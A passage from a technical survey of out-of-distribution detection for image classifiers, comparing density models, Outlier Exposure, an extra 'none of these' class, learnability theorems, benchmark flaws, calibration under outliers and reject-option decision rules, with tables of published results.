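This fraction rises whenever p(x|in) rises, so it ranks images in the same order as the density. The two scores therefore have the same AUC and FPR95.

The equivalence is bad news for density, because a network can separate photographs from noise without learning what distinguishes a truck from a tractor. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained such a discriminator on CIFAR-10, and its loss fell almost to zero in the first few passes through the data. They compared it with two generative models that estimate density, PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder. The table gives AUCs:

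| Score | Uniform noise | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ density | 100% | 7.1% | 89.0% | 53.0% |
| Autoencoder density | 100% | 21.0% | 83.0% | 51.3% |
| Noise discriminator | 100% | 71.2% | 34.7% | 47.3% |

All three scores are perfect on noise and close to chance on CIFAR-100. The AUC of 7.1% means PixelCNN++ nearly always gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The scores would agree if every model had reached its ideal solution. They disagree on natural images because random noise almost never looks like a photograph, so training hardly constrains the models on those images.

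A more accurate density model wouldn't necessarily detect novel inputs better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues point out that the odds of x being an outlier are proportional to p(x|out)/p(x|in), and a density model estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, outliers follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by their true density gives an AUC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks lower numbers as more familiar and gives 92%, the best possible here. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would give 8%.

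Density also depends on how one records the input. Using the logarithm of a fruit's weight instead of the weight can change which fruit has the highest density, but it doesn't change the ratio of two distributions' densities at the same fruit. The level of detail also affects probability. Suppose half of a collection shows dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half shows cats of 10 breeds. A model of breeds would assign a typical dog's breed a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's, although neither animal is novel.

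Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a real network. They described the features of ImageNet images with one bell curve per class, then gradually replaced the fitted shapes with round ones. As they did, the model got worse at describing familiar images but steadily better at detecting new classes.

Using a ratio of densities requires choosing a source of outliers, as Meinke and Hein did for CCU. A poor choice can leave the problem unsolved. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used as outliers CIFAR-10 images with 10% of their pixels altered, the ratio from two PixelCNN++ models still had an AUC of only 12.6% on house numbers.

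### Three scores from the same two estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare three ways to rank inputs: by p(in|x) alone, by its product with the trained confidence c, and by the mixture's confidence. With two classes, the product and the mixture can put the same two inputs in opposite orders:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| p(in\|x) | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Trained confidence | 0.60 | 0.95 |
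| Product | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mixture's confidence | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Input A is probably familiar but hard to classify, and B is easy to classify but may well be an outlier. The mixture ranks B higher because it adds half of the outlier probability back to the top class, which gives B an extra 0.225 and A only 0.05. The mixture's confidence can also be written as 1/K + p(in|x) × (c − 1/K), so for a given p(in|x) and K it depends on how far the trained confidence is above 1/K. With two classes, A's is only slightly above. The share of outlier probability added to the top class shrinks as K grows, and with more than 20 classes the mixture ranks A higher, as the product does.

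Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product when nobody knows what the outliers will be like, though they leave open whether the mixture is fundamentally better in some cases. The product is high only if both estimates are high, and it avoids the mixture's failure on the one-euro coins. With 20 issuing countries, the mixture gives 0.05 to both the common side of a coin and a poker chip, whereas the product gives 0.05 to the coin and almost 0 to the chip.

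A popular method called energy-based detection turns out to use p(in|x) alone. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. Training pulls it towards a low value m_in on familiar inputs and a high value m_out on surrogates, with squared penalties. For an input x, the expected penalty is proportional to

p(in|x) × (E − m_in)² + (1 − p(in|x)) × (m_out − E)²

which is smallest when E = p(in|x) × m_in + (1 − p(in|x)) × m_out. The best energy therefore falls in a straight line as p(in|x) rises. Since softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, a network can have the right energy and the right trained prediction at once.

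### Surrogates help with far outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with almost nine million OpenImages photographs available as surrogates. They used the same network design and training schedule throughout, so that any differences would come from the objectives. The table gives FPR95, and the averages cover seven outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. The last three columns show one network with a "none of these" class, scored in three ways.

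| Known classes | Outliers | Plain training | Outlier Exposure | p(in\|x) | Product | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 53.0% | 15.2% | 18.8% | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 11.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 93.9% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
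| CIFAR-100 | Average | 67.6% | 35.0% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 33.4% |

The researchers repeated the comparison with other surrogates and with animal photographs from ImageNet. Averaged over all five settings, FPR95 was 60.8% for plain training, 19.5% for Outlier Exposure, and between 19.3% and 19.6% for the "none of these" class, depending on the score. The choice between a uniform target and an extra class therefore made almost no difference to detection.

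The averages don't show that both methods reject far outliers much more reliably than near ones. Both reject all the classroom images and nearly all the noise, which lowers the averages. But with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, they still accept more than half of the CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, both are worse than plain training at rejecting CIFAR-10 images.

On its own, p(in|x) is the best score for house numbers and the worst for the other CIFAR dataset. In the fifth row, it accepts 93.9% of outliers, barely better than the 95% a random score would accept. So any success the product and the mixture have on near outliers seems to come mostly from the trained prediction. The discriminator in Meinke and colleagues' ProoD also separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 poorly on its own.

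One likely explanation is that the network learned to recognize which collection an image comes from. It accepted only 0.05% of held-out OpenImages photographs, although such a broad collection presumably includes plenty of cats and trucks. A detector that rejected only new kinds of object would have accepted those images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images look alike in style and resolution, so this kind of cue doesn't help tell them apart. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated detection gain to the same kind of confusion.

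### The objection that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is unsuited to detecting new ones. Some detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label, and others measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data, and both can mislead.

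A classifier can be confident about the label of a novel input and uncertain about the label of a familiar one. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 automobiles and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a network should be uncertain which label applies. Detectors based on label uncertainty separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 60%.

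Such failures are common in larger models too. Across 14 networks and three sets of outliers for ImageNet, classifier confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did no better than chance at detecting sentence pairs from a different source, with an FPR95 of about 95%.

To test features, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and the very outliers it would have to detect, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even this "oracle" made mistakes on difficult outliers, because the network had never learned features that separate them from familiar images. With the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUC against new ImageNet classes was still more than 5 points below a perfect score.

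Useful features can also be hard to find among irrelevant ones. When the researchers used the outliers to select the most informative directions in feature space, the AUC of a distance-based detector rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions selected for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so a designer can't know which directions to use without a sample of the outliers.

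Li and colleagues also reject disagreement between models as a sign of novelty. They argue that unlimited familiar data would remove a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its parameters, so the disagreement would disappear even though outliers still exist. They trained a last-layer Bayesian model to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting outliers as the training set grew.

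This objection is strong against models whose parameters the familiar data can fully determine, such as a single linear layer, but weaker against a Gaussian process like the one SNGP approximates. However many lemons and grapefruits such a model is trained on, its predictions stay uncertain for fruit weights far from those in the training data. But it can't detect that a 300-gram fruit is of a new kind.

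### How far the objection reaches

Li and colleagues extend their criticism to Outlier Exposure because its only possible answers are still the known classes. But its ideal output is the mixture, so its confidence does depend on p(in|x). The method targets the right quantity for the surrogate outliers, but what it learns from them may not carry over to other novel inputs.

In tests, Outlier Exposure improved detection of most sets of new classes, but it didn't help with handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs.

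The errors they call irreducible are irreducible only for a given set of features, and training with surrogates can change the features. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that shared all but its last layer with a discriminator trained to tell familiar images from surrogates. The classifier's own loss didn't involve the surrogates, yet the average FPR95 of its confidence fell from 53.0% to 29.3%. On CIFAR-100 images, it fell only from 60.4% to 58.6%.

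Li and colleagues tested the "none of these" class in a small experiment. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the extra class works only if the training outliers resemble those that appear in use, a condition they consider unrealistic for something like autonomous driving.

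This experiment used only two classes of surrogates, so it can't show that a broad collection would fail. The CIFAR results are better evidence. Millions of varied surrogates were enough for the model to reject house numbers, which were absent from training, but they helped little with classes that resemble the known ones. The objection is therefore strong for near outliers but weak for far ones.

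### What learning theory rules out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a detector can succeed if it learns only from familiar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error for every pair of familiar and novel sources under consideration. No algorithm can do this if the sources are unrestricted.

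No algorithm can learn the best rule for every orchard from a kitchen scale's readings alone if novel and familiar fruit can weigh the same. Suppose the novel fruits in one orchard are melons, and the best rule accepts anything that weighs about 300 grams as a grapefruit. In another orchard, most inputs are mangoes that also weigh about 300 grams, so the best rule rejects that weight. The training data consists of the same lemons and grapefruits in both orchards, so the algorithm must learn the same rule for both, and that rule will be wrong in one of them.

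Garov and Chaudhuri proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a detector can't always reliably separate familiar inputs from outliers, even when the two never overlap. A finite sample always leaves gaps between the training examples, and outliers might fill any of them. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps risks accepting outliers, but one that rejects them will also reject new familiar inputs. If a share α of inputs are outliers, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). With 1% outliers, that bound is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error from accepting every input.

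Further assumptions make detection possible:

| What one assumes about the two sources | Does enough data eventually work? | Is there an amount of data that always suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and one has a density that changes smoothly at a known rate | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
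| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

A detector is simple to build when the gap between familiar inputs and outliers is known. If every outlier is more than 20 grams away from any weight a familiar fruit can have, the scale can accept any fruit within 20 grams of a training example. It will never accept an outlier, and as the training set grows it will accept nearly every familiar fruit. If the familiar inputs fill a convex region, the detector can accept everything that lies between training examples. But if most of those inputs lie on a circle, it will reject each new one there, because a new point on the circle is never between the earlier ones.

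These theorems make the disagreement more precise but can't settle it. A gap in weight is easy to check, but for images the gap must be in a representation that reflects what they show. Feature collapse can close that gap, as it did when Li and colleagues' network gave dogs and cats nearly the same features.

Fang and colleagues also prove that when the sources don't overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR images, so the guarantee has no practical value. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. None of these results covers detectors trained on surrogates, which add outside information about what outliers look like. That information helps only to the extent that the real outliers resemble the surrogates.

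### A plant-disease test

If Outlier Exposure and the extra class estimate the same quantities, a large difference between them needs an explanation. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, found one when training networks to recognize four diseases of apple leaves and healthy leaves. The surrogates were 1,600 photographs of assorted objects, and the test outliers were cars, textures and flowers:

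| Method | Accuracy | AUC, cars | AUC, textures | AUC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100% |
| Separate yes/no outputs | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 21.2% |
| "None of these" class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

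The comparison changed several things at once, so the extra class's large apparent advantage may not come from the extra class alone. The network with the extra class had a separate yes/no output for every class, whereas Outlier Exposure used softmax. That difference alone can matter a lot, since yes/no outputs nearly doubled the AUC on flowers without any outliers in training (second row). The extra-class network also started from general ImageNet weights, while Outlier Exposure started from a finished leaf classifier and adjusted it at a much lower learning rate, because training from scratch had been unstable. Shah tried only a few settings for each method.

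The extra class, Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning were all trained with the same 1,600 images marked as outliers. Shah excludes the extra class from the ranking and treats it as an approximate upper limit because it needs labelled outliers in training, but the other two methods used them too, so this is no reason to treat it differently. The result is a good reason to try an extra class with yes/no outputs, but it doesn't overturn Bitterwolf and colleagues' finding that the two approaches perform about equally when the training is the same.

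These outliers were also not very similar to the familiar images, which all showed apple leaves. Apple leaves are easy to tell from cars and fairly easy to tell from flowers. Images of an apple disease missing from the training data would have been a harder test, and probably a more important one for growers.

### When the outliers aren't outliers

A flawed benchmark can also make a detector look poor. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a document detector whose AUC was 32.6%, far below chance. The benchmark used memos as outliers, but memos were one of the network's training classes. The detector measured distance from the training documents, so it correctly treated memos as familiar, which was scored as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUC rose to 91.1%.

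Balachandran derived a warning sign from this case: a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the outliers separates them almost perfectly, while detectors trained only on familiar data do badly. The sign appeared in 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and in one of 32 clean tests. Among 24 standard pairings of known classes and outliers, it appeared only for a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair and not a leak. So this mistake doesn't explain why near outliers are difficult in the standard image benchmarks.

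The same study offers some support for Li and colleagues. In 19 clean tests on images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained with labelled outliers had AUCs between 87% and 100%. Detectors trained without outliers usually came within 10 points of it on near outliers. In the hardest case, where the outliers were newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the linear classifier reached 88% and the best of the other detectors only 60%. The network's internal signals often contained enough information to spot the outliers, but a detector trained only on familiar data had no way to identify the relevant signals.

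Other benchmarks contain the opposite error, because some of their test outliers show objects from known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared full outlier sets for ImageNet with small samples from which the creators of the NINCO test set had removed such images by hand. For SSB-hard, a near set, the best FPR95 fell from 33.1% on the full set to 24.0% on the cleaned sample. For its easier counterpart, it fell from 30.0% to 7.3%. The cleaned samples have only 208 and 151 images, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that mislabelled outliers make some detectors look worse than they are.

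### Current results on near outliers

Detection of near outliers has improved a great deal, though unevenly. Rozumnyi and colleagues report these best results among the models and detectors they tested, with ImageNet as the known classes:

| Outliers | Best FPR95 | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

An FPR95 of 16.9% on hand-checked near outliers would have been remarkable a few years ago. The last row shows that this progress is fragile, since the best detector still accepts about two thirds of the misfiled photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

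Image-and-text models have also lowered error rates on the CIFAR pairs. InterNeg, the CLIP-based method of Xu and colleagues, has an FPR95 of 37.3% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 60.1% in the other direction, compared with 54.1% and 84.6% for Outlier Exposure in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. CLIP's training data probably included most of the "novel" objects and their names, so these results aren't directly comparable.

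Most detectors that work on an existing classifier still detect far outliers much better than near ones. In *Mining the Shadows* (2026), plain confidence has an average AUC of 83.3% on near outliers and 90.1% on far ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal to existing detectors, and its best combination for one modern image network has an FPR95 of 52.6% on near outliers and 37.2% on far ones.

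A detector can also work well on only a very narrow range of novel inputs. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ViM, which combines logits with features, accepts only 10.5% of texture images but 80.4% of SSB-hard images. Plain confidence accepts 74.5% of SSB-hard images.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in such reversals. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on outliers close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on outliers further from it. In fine-tuned vision transformers, a different group of detectors did best.

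Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then predicted which detectors would suit a new network from eight measurements of its features and weights, such as how tightly the training images cluster by class. Choosing detectors this way reduced the average shortfall from the best available choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. They needed no outliers to make predictions for the new network, but they had learned the relationship from other networks' results on outliers. Fang and colleagues' warning against expecting a universal detector seems to hold in practice, though the right choice may be easier to predict than their theorems suggest.

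### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would compare Outlier Exposure, an extra class and an ensemble, with the same network and amount of training for each. Outlier Exposure and the extra class both need surrogate outliers, so they would share one set. Someone else would choose the test outliers after training finished.

Those outliers should come from the same collection as the known classes, so that a model can't detect them by differences in style or image quality. They could be drawn from classes held out of that collection, but those classes would also have to be missing from any earlier training. Li and colleagues found that detection of new ImageNet classes was much better in networks whose pretraining data included the larger ImageNet collection that those classes came from. Such networks may be very useful, but their success isn't evidence that a model can recognize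 something it has never encountered.

The test should also vary how closely the surrogates resemble the outliers, and include a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers to show how good detection can be. If detection stayed close to that classifier's level as the surrogates became less relevant, Li and colleagues would be wrong about models trained with surrogates. If it fell towards chance, and adding more varied surrogates didn't help, their objection would hold for near outliers.

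Finally, researchers would have to check the values of p(in|x) as well as its ranking of inputs. If outliers are as common as the model assumes, one in five of the inputs it gives a p(in|x) of 0.2 should be familiar. The CIFAR, ImageNet and plant-disease comparisons report only AUC and FPR95, which depend only on the ranking.

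## What each representation does to calibration and decisions

A model can give outliers lower confidence than familiar inputs and still assign the wrong probabilities, and people usually act on those probabilities. The mixture model combines novelty and ambiguity into one confidence score, while a "none of these" class or a separate density estimate keeps them apart. Whether one number is enough depends on what it should predict and how people will use it.

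### Calibration when no listed answer is right

Calibration compares confidence with the share of correct predictions, so someone first has to decide what counts as correct on an outlier. Researchers use at least three conventions:

- They leave outliers out of the test, which measures calibration on known inputs only.
- They count any answer on an outlier as an error, because every answer names a known class.
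- They label outliers as class K+1, as Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz do, so that "none of these" can be a correct answer with a confidence of its own.

A classifier that is well calibrated on known inputs can be badly overconfident when some inputs are outliers. Suppose that when it gives a known input a confidence of 0.9, it is right about 90% of the time, and then 20% of all inputs become outliers. If outliers receive 0.9 as often as known inputs do, every 1,000 predictions at that confidence include 800 known inputs and 200 outliers. The classifier is right about 720 of the known inputs and none of the outliers, so its accuracy is 72% and it is overconfident by 0.18. If outliers receive 0.9 only a quarter as often as known inputs do, they make up about 6% of those predictions, and accuracy is 85%. In general, if a classifier is calibrated on known inputs, its accuracy at a given confidence is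 that confidence times the share of those predictions that are for known inputs. Recalibrating on known data can't correct for this share, because known data contains no outliers.

A mixture model with an accurate p(in|x) greatly reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If c is the trained confidence, the chance that the top class is correct is p(in|x) × c, and the mixture's confidence exceeds this by (1 − p(in|x))/K. Averaged over all inputs, 1 − p(in|x) equals the share of outliers, so with 20% outliers the mixture is overconfident by an average of 0.02 with ten classes and 0.1 with two. The largest known-class probability from an ideal K+1-class classifier is exactly p(in|x) × c, so it isn't overconfident.

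### Outlier Exposure's calibration results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration under the second convention, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong. They compared ordinary networks with copies trained with Outlier Exposure, and chose each network's softmax temperature using held-out known images. They sorted the test predictions by confidence into bins of about 100 and took the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

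They also had to deal with the floor at 1/K, since a softmax confidence can't reach 0 even when accuracy is 0. Their remedy, posterior rescaling, stretches the range from 1/K to 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1:

rescaled confidence = (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes:

| Known classes | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | Ordinary, rescaled | Outlier Exposure, rescaled |
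|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 6.9 |

Outlier Exposure cuts the error by more than 40% in every row. Rescaling helps mainly with ten classes, where the lowest possible confidence is 0.1, and makes little difference with 100 or 200.

The calibration tests probably used one outlier for every five known images, as the paper's detection tests did, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe equal numbers. With equal numbers, a ten-class network that was perfectly calibrated on known images and exactly uniform on outliers would have an error of 7.1 points before rescaling, because half of its predictions would be too confident by 0.1. The house-number network's error was only 4.8 points, and it separated outliers from known images almost perfectly,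 so errors on the two groups can't have offset each other within bins. With one outlier for every five known images, the ideal network's error would be 4.1 points. That ratio would make the tests closer to realistic use than equal numbers would.

Rescaling turns a confidence of 1/K into 0. This is correct for an outlier, which the classifier can't label correctly, but too low for a familiar input that fits all the classes equally well, and these averages don't show that error. For example, the kitchen scale gives a 200-gram fruit a confidence of 0.5 and classifies such fruits correctly half of the time, but rescaling lowers that confidence to 0. With ten classes the error is smaller, since a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.56.

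### A test on brain recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, August 2026) shows that calibration on known data can do little to protect a system in use. Bomatter and Gouk trained a network to classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. They created outliers by changing the sampling rate of the test recordings from 100 to 200 measurements per second, a mismatch that also happens by accident in practice.

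Bomatter and Gouk then gave the system two ways to refuse to answer. The first used known recordings to convert the network's confidence into a calibrated probability, and refused whenever that probability was below 60%. The second used an outlier detector called SITN, which turns each recording into random noise with a generative model and flags the recording if the noise doesn't have the expected distribution. They set the detector's threshold to reject about 1% of known recordings.

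| Rule for refusing | Answered, known only | Accuracy, known only | Answered, with outliers | Accuracy, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Low calibrated confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Outlier detector | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

On known recordings, refusing low-confidence cases raised accuracy by more than three points, while the outlier detector barely helped. When outliers made up half of the test, the detector helped more than the confidence rule. With the confidence rule alone, the classifier still answered 89% of recordings and was correct on only 69% of those, although the rule accepted only predictions with a calibrated probability of at least 60%. Using both rules kept accuracy at 84.1%, but the classifier then refused most of the altered recordings and some of the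 known ones.

These outliers do have correct labels, because changing a recording's sampling rate doesn't change whether the brain is abnormal. The figures imply that the network classified 54.5% of the altered recordings correctly, so a uniform prediction of 0.5 would have been nearly calibrated on them.

This test was also easy for the detector. Its AUC was 98.9% for the change in sampling rate but 60.4% for a mild change in filtering, so it would miss many recordings with the filtering change.

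*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that a method that improves outlier detection may disturb calibration on known inputs, because it changes predictions on inputs that are hard to identify as known or as outliers. Its remedy is selective calibration, which lets the model refuse inputs on which its confidence is likely to be misleading, rather than those it will probably get wrong. For example, a confidence of 0.5 is accurate when two classes are equally likely, so selective calibration gives no reason to refuse that input.

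### Equal confidence, different decisions

A single confidence can also lead to the wrong decision even when every estimate behind it is correct. Suppose a two-class mixture model receives two inputs. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer or for any answer on an outlier, and 0.5 for referring the input to a person.

| | Input X | Input Y |
|---|---|---|
| p(in\|x) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trained confidence | 0.6 | 1.0 |
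| Mixture's confidence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the answer is correct | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected cost of accepting the answer | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cost of referring | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X could be a 210-gram fruit on the kitchen scale that is certainly a lemon or a grapefruit, though it's hard to tell which. Y is probably not a known fruit, but if it is, it's clearly a grapefruit. The system should accept its answer for X and refer Y, for a total loss of 0.9. But any threshold on the mixture's confidence treats the two alike, so the system must either accept both, for a loss of 1.2, or refer both, for a loss of 1.0.

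Rescaling doesn't help, because it turns both confidences into 0.2, which happens to be right for Y but is far too low for X. Any other correction based only on the mixture's confidence has the same problem, because that confidence is the same for both inputs.

### The best rule for refusing

Without outliers, the best rule is to refuse whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing, so the decision depends only on the risk of error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970.

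Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended the rule to a mix of known inputs and outliers. Write p for p(in|x), and let a wrong answer on a known input cost 1. Answering on an outlier costs A, refusing a known input costs R, and refusing an outlier costs B, which is less than A. The expected costs for one input are

- p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × A for answering, and
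- p × R + (1 − p) × B for refusing.

Setting the first below the second and dividing by p gives the condition for answering:

(1 − c) + (A − B) × (1 − p)/p < R

The first term is the risk of error if the input is known. The second term grows with the odds that the input is an outlier, which depend on the outlier rate and on how much better the input fits the outlier source than the known one. In the example, A is 1 and both R and B are 0.5. The left side is 0.4 for X and 2 for Y, so only Y exceeds the limit of 0.5.

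With these penalties, the condition simplifies to c > 0.5/p. The trained confidence must exceed 0.5 when the input is certainly known (p = 1) and 0.625 when p is 0.8. If p is 0.5 or less, no trained confidence is high enough. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form for a system with a limit on how often it can refuse, and describe it as a confidence threshold that varies by input.

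They also prove that a fixed threshold on the trained confidence can fail completely. Suppose a photograph has a 0.18 chance of showing a truck, a 0.02 chance of showing an automobile and a 0.8 chance of showing something else. A classifier trained only on trucks and automobiles divides each of their probabilities by the sum of the two, so it reports "truck" at 0.9. That sum shrinks as "something else" becomes more likely, so the confidence can stay high even when the photograph probably shows neither a truck nor an automobile.

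It is often hard to put a number on how bad each outcome is. Franc and colleagues therefore also consider designers who instead set limits, such as answering at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of outliers, and who want as few errors as possible among the known inputs the classifier answers. The best score is again the risk of error plus a constant times the ratio p(x|out)/p(x|in). The limits determine the constant, and the designer doesn't need to know how common outliers are.

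They illustrated this with three overlapping classes of points on a line and outliers clustered at the centre of one class, where the classifier was confident. With the limits of 70% and 20%, ranking by the density ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known points, and the best combination of the two scores lowered it to 13.3%. Ranking by the risk of error alone couldn't meet the limits.

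Keeping both scores is useful when the right way to combine them varies, since any fixed combination could be stored as a single number. Suppose one input has p = 0.9 and c = 0.6, and another has p = 0.6 and c = 0.9. Each answer has a 0.54 chance of being correct. If accepting an outlier carries a loss of 1, like any other error, the expected loss from accepting either answer is 0.46. If it carries a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.56 for the first answer and 0.86 for the second, so a system that can refer inputs at a loss of 0.6 should now refer only the second.

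Using two separate thresholds, as Bomatter and Gouk did, is simpler but not quite optimal. Suppose R and both thresholds are 0.5. An input whose two terms are 0.3 each would pass both tests, but the system should refuse because the sum, 0.6, exceeds R.

### How much the second score helps in practice

Gains on real images have been uneven. Franc and colleagues combined plain confidence with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images. They used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and required each method to accept 80% of known images. The error rate on the accepted known images was 0.652% for the combination, 0.665% for the distance score and 0.676% for plain confidence. The combination could hardly have done worse than either score alone, because it includes each as a special case and they chose its weight on the same images they used to evaluate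 it. They also set a lenient limit on outliers, at the level of the worst method in the comparison.

Narasimhan and colleagues turned their rule into practical plug-in estimators by inserting existing scores into the formula. They prove that the errors in the two estimates limit how much more loss these estimators incur than the ideal rule. The estimate of p(x|in)/p(x|out) is the weak point, because most detection scores only rank inputs without estimating this ratio.

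The table compares plain confidence with two ways of combining it with the same outlier score. SIRC, an earlier method, multiplies the two scores after transforming them, and the plug-in estimator adds them. The figures are average costs over all refusal rates, with an accepted outlier counting three times as much as a wrong answer. Lower is better:

| Known classes | Outliers | Plain confidence | SIRC | Plug-in |
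|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.461 |
| ImageNet | Faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | Scenes | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O (unlisted objects) | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in, the theoretically better combination, benefits more from the outlier score when the score works, but does worse than ignoring the score when it is misleading. On the eight outlier sets tested with ImageNet, the plug-in beat plain confidence on five and lost on three.

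*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, March 2026) made a broader comparison and found smaller benefits. It paired plain confidence with many outlier scores and gave each score its own threshold. The measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, plain confidence alone scored 67.4 on near outliers and 57.0 on far ones. Adding the best second score raised these to 67.7 and 59.2.

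These comparisons use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a second score can never lower the result. In a fairer check, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using one set of outliers, CIFAR-10, and tested them on another, handwritten digits. Using both scores still gave the best F1, 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for the outlier score alone.

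Better training helped more than adding a second score did. The SURE+ training recipe combines stronger image distortions with averaging the network's weights over time. With plain confidence as the only score, it reached 70.7 on near outliers and 61.4 on far ones, partly because the network classified more known images correctly. The plug-in estimators from Narasimhan and colleagues had nearly the same F1 as plain confidence in this comparison.

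### Spotting the classifier's own errors

Training a classifier to handle outliers can make its ordinary mistakes harder to catch. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether confidence separates a network's correct answers from its wrong ones on known images, with no outliers included. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers accepted when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of correct ones.

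| Known classes | Network | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 43.3% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
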